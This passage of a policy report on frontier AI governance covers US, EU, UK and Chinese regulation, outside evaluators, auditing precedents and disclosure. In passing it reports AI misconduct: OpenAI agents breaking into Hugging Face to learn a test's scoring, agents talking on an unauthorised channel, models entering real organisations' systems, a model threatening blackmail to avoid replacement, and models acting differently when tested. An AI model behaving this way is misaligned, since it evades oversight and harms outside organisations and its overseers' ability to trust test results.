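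SB 53 gives no official the power to block a release. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the attorney general could have asked a court to enforce the ban. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar history. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law. The final version drops the ban and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The office will have staff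 whose regular job is to read companies' filings, but they cannot refuse a release.

Both legislatures voted to ban the release of models that were too dangerous, but the governor's objections kept the ban out of the law in both states. The term "unreasonable risk" would have been hard to apply, but a court would have had to define it. Under the enacted laws, a company can legally accept a very high risk as long as it describes its process accurately and follows it.

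### Federal attempts to override state law

The Trump administration wants to stop states from writing such laws. In December 2025 the president signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Only the Constitution, an act of Congress or a federal rule that Congress has authorised can do that.

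In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override state laws like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). By then Colorado had already replaced its law with a weaker one, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from Musk's xAI and the Justice Department.

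Congress can override state law but has struggled to agree on how to do so. Senators rejected one broad proposal by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws it considered too burdensome.

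In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a 269-page draft bill that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI. In return, the largest developers would have had to publish safety plans, submit to outside audits and pay up to $1 million a day for each violation (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). This fine would be much harder to ignore than SB 53's because it accrues daily, so a company could owe up to $365 million for one violation that lasted a year.

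Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar new state duties on developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan is now rewriting it to override only weaker state laws. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes.

The choice between the two versions could determine whether any American authority gets the power to stop a model in the next few years. Trahan's revision would probably let a state pass a law allowing its regulator to block dangerous models, which the June draft would have prevented. Someone would still have to decide which of two laws is stronger, and that is difficult if one has higher fines and the other covers more companies. Democrats, who will control both chambers from January, are more likely to favour her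 version, but the president can veto it.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord calls for controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to receive reports and make sure the company fixes problems.

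The accord covers training as well as release, which makes it broader than most frontier laws. It leaves each company to decide how much risk is acceptable. Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that no public authority receives the auditors' reports or can punish a company that breaks its word. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally" binding, while Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, called its commitments voluntary. Congress has not passed the accord into law, and it contains no penalty that a court could apply.

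A company that breaks a promise could still face legal consequences. If it told customers that an outside auditor had checked its controls when none had, the FTC could treat that as deception. This gives companies a reason to describe their compliance accurately, but it does not require them to hire a strict auditor or act on the findings.

On 3 December government officials and the companies set dates, which CNA (2026) reports from a White House statement:

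- By 31 December 2026, the companies will form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for monitoring their models.
- By 31 January 2027, they will have minimum standards for their internal controls.
- Also by 31 January, they "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

These dates make the accord easier to check, because whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31 is a matter of fact. But they leave only a month between the deadline for hiring auditors and the target for the board reviews, so a board committee could easily meet before its auditor has tested much and would then depend on management's account. Companies such as Meta and Alphabet, which had no such committee, would need to change the most to comply. At Meta, though, Mark Zuckerberg could remove the committee's members at will.

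President Trump was also pressing the industry to keep developing AI. He called warnings about AI a hoax and said that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’*. The criminal power is poorly suited to accidents because the federal hacking law punishes intentional break-ins. Prosecutors would struggle to show that anyone at OpenAI meant its agents to attack Hugging Face.

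On 19 September, a week after several AI leaders called for slower development, Trump wrote that he "will not stand by and let this happen", as Hindustan Times' *Trump doubles down on AI push amid industry-wide slowdown calls* reports. He announced no penalty for companies that slow down, and Japan Today's *Trump says he will not tolerate attempts to slow AI growth* describes the post as an attack on critics of AI and data centres more generally. An executive could still take the post as a threat, because the administration had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk over a different dispute. The threat looks weak so far, since officials met Anthropic to discuss the accord three days after the company announced that it would delay its next model.

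### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The FTC, a federal agency, is using powers that do not depend on the companies' consent. It confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers. It had opened the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Capelouto and Gold (2026) report in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the investigation also covers the outside evaluator METR. They expected the agency to demand information within weeks. Keith (2026) notes in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the FTC has not said whether it has found any violations.

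The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A company deceives customers if it misleads them about something important, for instance by calling a test environment secure when its engineers know otherwise. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Under the unfairness rule, a public body weighs a product's harms against its benefits, which is close to deciding how much risk is acceptable.

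The FTC can also ask a federal court to halt a practice before finishing its own case. This is the closest federal law comes to a power to stop a frontier model before it does harm, although it would be a very ambitious use of a consumer law. The agency would have to persuade a judge with evidence that injury was likely, so it could not reject a model on its own because of worrying test results. It usually cannot fine a company for a first offence unless the company has broken a specific rule or an earlier order.

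The FTC's independence is also in doubt. The president appoints its commissioners, and its July proposal supported his campaign against state AI laws. The agency has not explained its interest in METR, which could reflect concern about how thoroughly outsiders test models or could discourage a group that has reported on the companies' failures.

### Whether companies may slow down together

Companies that fear falling behind if they slow down alone could all slow down together, but American antitrust law makes that risky. In September Amodei asked the government for a "limited" exemption so that companies could cooperate, according to reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ κόντρα στην έκκληση των ηγετών τεχνολογίας για επιβράδυνση της AI*, which cites the Washington Post.

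Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agree not to train larger models for six months. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to competitors who agree to limit what they produce. Customers would wait longer for better models, and the three companies could charge more for the old ones in the meantime. This ban covers only agreements, so Anthropic and OpenAI would probably break the law if their chief executives settled the dates together, but not if Anthropic announced a delay and OpenAI then independently decided to delay as well.

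Safety is a weak defence for competitors who agree to restrict competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, holding that competitors may not justify restricting competition by claiming that competition itself is harmful. The argument for a joint slowdown in AI is nearly the same. An agreement on how to test models would be much easier to defend, because companies that use the same tests can still compete on quality, price and speed.

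Competition authorities have reason to be suspicious of talks between competitors, even when the talks are about public benefits. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI companies that met to discuss safeguards could likewise agree to do no more than the minimum.

The White House Accord commits its signatories to meet regularly and set standards, but the president's signature does not suspend the Sherman Act. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it does not intend to challenge a particular plan. A state attorney general or a customer could still sue, and a customer who wins can claim three times the loss.

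Congress could exempt an agreement to pause for a fixed period under official supervision from antitrust law, but leave out any discussion of prices. It could also order every covered company to slow down, so that none of them would need an agreement. The companies may lobby together for such a law, since the Constitution protects their right to petition the government. The antitrust problem is therefore a good reason to give a public body the power to impose a pause, but it does not help decide when a pause is worth the delay.

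### The United Kingdom and China

No British public body has a general power to block the release of a frontier model because it is too dangerous. The AI Security Institute, part of the government's technology department, tests advanced models, sometimes before release, but companies give it access voluntarily and it can only advise them. Other regulators can act in their own fields. The medicines regulator, for example, can keep an unsafe AI medical device off the market. Britain has no risk limit for frontier models like those the Health and Safety Executive applies to industrial sites.

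China's Cyberspace Administration can effectively refuse a release. Under rules in force since August 2023, if a company offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, it must undergo a security assessment and register with the regulator. In practice, it needs official approval before launch. The regulator focuses on the content of a model's answers, including on politics, much more than on whether the model could help someone make a weapon. The rules give the Chinese government more power over release than the EU has, but they don't cover training or internal use if the company doesn't offer the model to the public in mainland China.

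The table compares the regimes as they stood in early December 2026.

| Regime | Covers | Requires | Who sets acceptable risk | Power to stop a model before harm | Penalty | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models with systemic risk offered in the EU | Testing, risk reduction, security, incident reports | Company first; the Commission can challenge it | Yes, on the EU market; no approval needed before release | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Information requests; formal proceedings reportedly planned |
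| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | Published framework and model reports | Company | No | Up to $1 million per violation | No penalty publicly known |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California | Similar to California, with a dedicated state office | Company | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | In force from 1 January 2027 |
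| White House Accord | Six signatories | Internal controls, auditor, board committee | Company | No | None | Deadlines set on 3 December |
| FTC | Most companies doing business in the US | No unfair or deceptive practices | FTC and courts, case by case | Only through a court, and untried for this purpose | Court orders; fines in some cases | Investigation under way |
| United Kingdom | Companies that cooperate with the AI Security Institute | Nothing specific to frontier models | Company | No general power | None specific to frontier models | Voluntary testing |
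| China | Public generative AI services that could influence opinion | Security assessment and registration | Regulator, mainly for content | Yes, before public launch | Orders to correct or suspend a service; fines under other laws | Hundreds of services registered |

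## Auditors, outside evaluators and industry standards bodies

A regulator that relies on a company's account of its own safety needs someone to check that account. One way to check it is to test the model or its safeguards. In March 2026 a member of METR's staff spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*. In October one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, did the same at OpenAI and also found new weaknesses.

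An auditor can compare what a company did with what its policy required. If the policy calls for two tests before a release, the auditor looks for the records of both. This can reveal that the company broke its policy, but not that the policy was too weak. An investigator traces an incident back to its causes, and so needs logs and witnesses as well as the model.

The value of any such check depends on who chooses the checker, who pays, what the checker can see, who may publish the findings, and what happens if the findings are bad.

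### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic began in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture.

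METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require METR to remove narrowly defined kinds of information, but METR can then publicly question the removal without revealing the information. These are good terms, but so far only METR has them. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, has less access and needs permission to publish. Anthropic could therefore block an unfavorable finding about one of the gravest dangers, though it says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the review.

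Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends some secrecy because certain information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Giving outside evaluators access also gives attackers another target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

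Secrecy can still leave readers with little to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and describe the missing evidence in general terms, but readers have to take its word for the rest. Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public from this assessment, a much broader right than it had described three weeks earlier. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that no redaction mattered to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

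METR has shown that it will criticise a company that gives it access to unpublished material. Anthropic's February risk report included a section on the danger of AI automating AI research, and METR (2026) wrote in its review of that section that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model, which METR thought was weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. For its review, METR read five passages missing from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. An outsider with only the public report could have spotted some of the same flaws, but could not have known whether the missing passages fixed them.

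The companies have little financial leverage over METR, which accepts no payment for assessing risk and in August announced about $71 million in funding commitments. They have more leverage through control of access to their models. METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 assessments, 19 of them carried out in partnership with a company. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. A company that keeps its weights private can shut out an evaluator it dislikes, and METR would have much less to study if several companies did so.

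METR's small team is another limit. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where supervisors place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that this comparison counts against Anthropic. He says large banks get teams of examiners with rotating staff and decades of practice, whereas six people at a frontier company will spend most of their time keeping up with the paperwork. Bank examiners are also public officials whose agency can order a bank to change what it does, while METR can only publish.

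OpenAI's programme started later and is narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research (which studies whether models deceive their developers) and Goodfire (which examines models' inner workings). The four organisations will get some of the resources OpenAI's researchers have, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months and publish two reports.

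Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but finds that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. Each evaluator gets the access its project needs, which is less than an employee has. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and he thinks it looks a lot like contract work.

Apollo's publication rules include a reasonable condition that can protect OpenAI. OpenAI may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, but Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a manager ignored a warning about a model. If no document records the warning and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers only that OpenAI refused to confirm something and how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions.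 The condition keeps rumours out of the report, but it can also exclude true accounts of things that nobody wrote down.

Neither company has promised to stop if an evaluator objects. A regulator or a customer might still act on a bad published report, but that takes time, and the company can go ahead in the meantime.

### Investigation by invitation

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company let METR and Redwood examine the incident, and both published reports on 26 August. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have broken in mainly to learn how the test's scoring system worked, rather than to steal the answers.

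That conclusion is useful because it suggests addressing the agents' reason for breaking in, which locking away the answers would not have removed. It also came from people who had no part in designing the test and had little to lose by describing its failure bluntly.

But OpenAI could have refused to let anyone investigate. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates airliner crashes in the United States whether or not the airline agrees, and it can demand documents and testimony. An invited investigator sees only what the company agrees to show. OpenAI would have had more reason to keep METR out if it had expected more damaging findings, so voluntary investigations will tend to miss the cases that matter most.

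In response to the attack, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its models had got into the systems of real organisations. To its credit, the company did this without being forced to. But Anthropic ran the search itself, and an outside investigator with the right to repeat it could say whether there were only four incidents.

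### Government testers

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test models before release. In 2024, under earlier names, they jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before it came out and later published their findings. Taxpayers fund both bodies, so neither needs a company's money. Unlike nonprofits, they can also use secret intelligence about who is trying to build weapons or break into networks.

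Companies can refuse to give government testers access. Even the system that President Trump ordered in June 2026 for examining frontier models before release is voluntary, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains. Some people involved in the companies' plans for a standards body doubt that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the resources to test frontier models thoroughly. CAISI is also under political control, as part of the Department of Commerce, whose job includes promoting American business.

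The table applies the five questions to the checks that have taken place or begun.

| Check | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Access | Publication | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR inside Anthropic | Anthropic | METR takes no payment | Close to an employee's | METR, after redactions | Company decides |
| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI | METR takes no payment | What each project needs | Assessors, with limits | Company decides |
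| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI | METR takes no payment | By agreement with OpenAI | Both published reports | Company decides |
| British and American government testers | Government | Taxpayers | Voluntary | Government, usually in summary | They advise; company decides |

The European Commission's AI Office is in a stronger position than any of these, because it does not need an invitation.

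### What happens when a company picks and pays its auditor

A field experiment in Gujarat, India, measured how much it can matter who chooses and pays an auditor. The state required many factories to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who knew that an unwelcome result could mean losing the client.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Working with the regulator, they randomly put 233 of 473 plants under new rules for two years. The regulator's side assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Other teams repeated the measurements at some plants, and in the second year auditors earned more if their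 readings had been accurate.

Under the old system, auditors kept reporting readings just below the legal limit. They reported that about 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when about 59 per cent actually did. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. If pollution followed a bell curve, this would move a plant from the middle of the ranking to about the 42nd percentile. The dirtiest plants, which had the most reason to fear the regulator, made the largest cuts.

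The experiment is strong evidence that auditors who depend on a client skew their reports in its favour. Because it changed several things at once, it is weaker evidence on whether random assignment would have been enough without the repeat measurements or the accuracy bonus.

Some of this could easily be applied to AI. A government could collect a fee from every frontier company, use the money to pay evaluators, and assign them at random. Anthropic has itself proposed random assignment. Repeating measurements would also work for some tests. If one team reports that a model cannot break into a certain kind of network, a second team can repeat the test.

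Other parts of the Gujarat scheme would be harder to apply to AI. An auditor can measure how much smoke a chimney emits, but two honest experts can study the same model and disagree about whether its risk is acceptable. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors, whereas there are only a few frontier companies and perhaps a dozen organisations able to examine them, so a lottery would often pick the same organisations. The plants also faced a legal limit and a regulator who could punish them for exceeding it. In most places no official has set a limit on the risk from AI models, so truthful reports about them might change much less.

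### Audits required by law

Illinois's SB 315 provides for mandatory annual audits from 2028. Unlike voluntary schemes, this would stop a company from skipping the check when it expected a bad result. Evidence from Gujarat suggests, however, that the audits will be much less useful if each developer picks and pays its own auditor. The state could avoid this by assigning the auditors and charging developers for the audits.

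Australia may go further on access by requiring frontier companies that operate there to allow independent evaluation of their models. Its government announced in November 2026 that it would legislate for this, with a new regulator and "significant penalties", according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The government has not published a draft law, and it did not say in the announcement which companies the law would cover or when it would start.

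The 2025 version of SB 813, a Californian bill, would let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. If a certified model later injured someone or damaged property, the developer could use the certificate as a defence in court. This would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, which most voluntary schemes do not. It would also make lenient certifiers attractive to developers, and victims would bear the loss when a certifier was wrong. The attorney general could withdraw approval from a bad certifier, but would probably discover the problem only after several models had caused harm.

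AB 1405, also from 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and give the public a way to report auditor misconduct. An audit firm with a public record of complaints would find it harder to sell lenient audits, though the bill wouldn't specify who chooses the auditor. Accountants and surveyors already work under similar rules.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers (金融界, *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on such a body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

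Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly setting up an AI safety watchdog, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, it would support outside organisations that test models before release, write rules for reporting incidents, turn the companies' voluntary promises into specific practices, and set the qualifications for independent auditors. A working group was still debating whether the authority should test models itself, in addition to CAISI's testing.

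The companies first wanted the federal government to oversee the authority. The White House considered this and drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, publicly opposed new AI regulation, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Officials told the three companies to agree among themselves before the government got involved. The companies now plan to go ahead without government oversight and hope to launch the authority at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

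The companies will fund the authority, but this alone does not make it a sham, because stockbrokers fund the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) through their fees. Austin (2026) argues in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that FINRA works only because a public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it, and that no such agency oversees the AI companies' body.

A broker who deals with the public generally has to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel its members. An expelled firm has to stop selling shares to the public. The SEC must approve most changes to FINRA's rules, and it also inspects FINRA's work and hears appeals against its punishments. So although brokers fund FINRA, they cannot leave it and keep selling shares to the public, and they cannot quietly weaken its rules. An AI company could resign from the new authority unless a law or a contract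 prevented this. The September reports described no power to punish a member or stop a release, and the terms of membership had not been settled.

Public oversight can also fail. The SEC and FINRA's predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage over many years and missed the largest investment fraud in history. But when the fraud came to light, Congress could question SEC officials and reform the agency.

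The authority may leave out important developers. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably not be in the first round of evaluations, although a model that crossed the authority's threshold could come under its standards later. Some in the industry also fear that three large companies will write standards that keep smaller competitors out. The authority could miss a dangerous model from a company that stayed away while also burdening a harmless one from a company that needed its approval.

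The industry body's power over auditors deserves the most attention. If the companies' own body decides who is qualified to examine them, it could exclude an evaluator who had been too critical, without anyone interfering with a report. The people discussed as possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano of the OpenAI Foundation, though the companies had not approached everyone on the list. Both are among the leading experts on the subject. But if Barnes took the post, she would help write the qualifications for her own organisation's work.

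Banking supervision offers a more hopeful precedent. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that it also began as an agreement among the banks, and became binding only when legislatures wrote it into law. The authority could follow the same path if it writes clear standards now and a legislature makes them compulsory. But someone who had worked with an earlier industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, warned that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new body mainly in response to public worry. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft set up that forum in 2023, and three of them now think they need another organisation.

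### When Boeing checked its own aircraft

American aviation has clear safety standards and a strong public regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but the FAA lets manufacturers do much of the checking. It authorises some of Boeing's employees to approve designs on its behalf, because it has too few engineers to inspect every part of a modern aircraft. Boeing chooses these employees, pays them and decides whether to promote them.

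The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX under this system. The aircraft's new MCAS software could push the nose down automatically if a sensor showed that it was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. During development, Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move part of the tail about four times as far as originally designed, and important FAA staff did not learn of the change. In October 2018, a faulty reading triggered the software on a Lion Air flight, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in a similar way in March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people.

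A US House of Representatives committee report, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), found several cases in which Boeing employees who were supposed to act for the FAA knew of a problem and did not pass it on. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the authorised employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS.

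The committee's inquiry also revealed that, after the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash came a few months later. The FAA could have grounded the aircraft at any time but did so only after most other countries had.

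The FAA has relied on manufacturers' staff for decades, and flying became extremely safe in that time, so delegation alone cannot explain why oversight of the 737 MAX failed. It failed because the checkers depended on the company, the company changed the design late, and the regulator no longer understood the system well enough to notice. All of this could happen with frontier AI. A company might show evaluators one version of a model and then train it further before release. Under Google's proposal, developers would certify their own models, and a few visiting experts could easily miss a change the engineers did not think worth mentioning.

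AI failures can be harder to investigate and contain than aircraft failures. After the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, investigators recovered the flight recorders and traced the cause within weeks, whereas researchers often cannot explain why an AI model behaved as it did. Governments also grounded every 737 MAX within days of the second crash, but nobody could withdraw every copy of a model whose weights are public.

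Aviation's experience is also less alarming than it looks, because much of its oversight system survived the failure. In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA more say over which Boeing employees could act on the agency's behalf and required manufacturers to disclose more about critical systems. The FAA could take back some certification work because that work had originally been its own. No American agency has ever been responsible for certifying frontier models, so if the companies' checks on themselves fail, Congress will first have to create a regulator.

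## Disclosure, whistleblowers and legislative inquiries

METR's researchers at Anthropic can read documents that almost nobody else outside the company will see. The public instead learns about safety decisions when a company publishes information, a law requires it to report an incident, an employee speaks out, or a legislature questions an executive.

### What companies publish

When a company releases a frontier model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on how it tested the model and which safeguards it chose. A card may cover whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network, how often it refuses harmful requests, and whether it tried to deceive its testers. Some cards are well over 100 pages long. A risk report, such as those Anthropic publishes under its 2026 policy, can cover several models and gives the company's argument that the remaining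 risk is acceptable.

Companies sometimes publish embarrassing findings. In May 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 described a test in which the model worked for a fictional company and learned that an engineer about to replace it was having an affair. In most runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair. Without the card, few people outside Anthropic would have heard about the result.

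System cards are much less informative about the decision to release a model. Readers usually can't tell who argued against the release, whether a deadline cut testing short, or what result would have stopped the release. Companies also sometimes publish a card late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a card, saying it was not a frontier model. SB 53's requirement to publish a report at release does not apply to a model that a company keeps internal.

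Even a card that discloses every test result can mislead, because some recent models recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Rost argues that disclosure works best when secrecy is the only obstacle to judging a system, as with COMPAS, a commercial program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its maker keeps the method secret, but a statistician could assess it if a court forced the maker to hand it over.

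Rost's conclusions come from one analyst's ratings of six cases, and he admits they cannot separate the effect of more capable AI from the effect of weak institutions. But the problem with tests is real, and some cards now report how often a model seemed to suspect it was being tested, which at least helps readers judge how far to trust the results.

Publication obliges nobody to respond. Anthropic could have ignored METR's criticism of its February risk report.

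### What the scorecards measure

Few people have time to read hundreds of pages of system cards, so several groups turn companies' disclosures into scores. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned for a pause in AI development, publishes the AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, it collected public documents and companies' questionnaire answers on 35 indicators, and eight experts used this material to grade eight companies. The highest overall grade was C+, and no company got better than a D for its plans to control AI that might become much more capable than people.

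The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only what companies disclose. Researchers from Stanford and other American universities ask 100 yes-or-no questions about whether a company discloses information on matters such as its training data, computing power, risks and how people use its models. In December 2025 thirteen companies scored an average of 41, down from 58 in May 2024. The researchers had changed many of the questions and some of the companies, so the fall is not an exact measure of how much more secretive the industry became. Both indexes graded the seven companies below.

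| Company | AI Safety Index, December 2025 | Transparency index, December 2025 (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 46 |
| OpenAI | C+ | 35 |
| Google (Google DeepMind in the safety index) | C | 41 |
| xAI | D | 14 |
| Meta | D | 31 |
| DeepSeek | D | 32 |
| Alibaba | D− | 26 |

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani assessed how well sixteen companies had kept eight commitments that companies began making in July 2023. They turned the commitments into a detailed scoring guide and gave credit only for publicly disclosed behaviour. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was about 53 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

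One objection to these scores is that they measure disclosure rather than safety. If two companies run identical tests and only one publishes them, that company gets the better score even though their models are equally dangerous. A company that scores zero for protecting model weights has published no evidence of its security, but that security might be excellent, and describing it in detail could help thieves. IBM, which does not build the most capable models, scored highest in the transparency index, with 95.

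The objection is strongest when the transparency index is used as a measure of safety, but the index is meant to measure openness. The objection applies less to the AI Safety Index, because its experts also judge the quality of a company's plans, though they still depend on what the company chooses to reveal. Scorecards are therefore useful for checking whether companies keep their promises to publish, and for showing which ones ask the public to take their safety on trust. They are a poor way to decide which company's next model is safe to release, and a D does not prevent a company from releasing one.

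### Incidents that companies have to report

A law can force a company to reveal a failure. Under SB 53, developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the Code of Practice gives its signatories specific deadlines for a first report.

| Rule | Incident | Deadline once the company knows |
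|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| SB 53 | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code | A death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

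The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. Most incidents that count under SB 53 involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls and this materially raises the risk of a catastrophe, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. A developer may therefore not have to report an agent that breaks into a website but hurts nobody.

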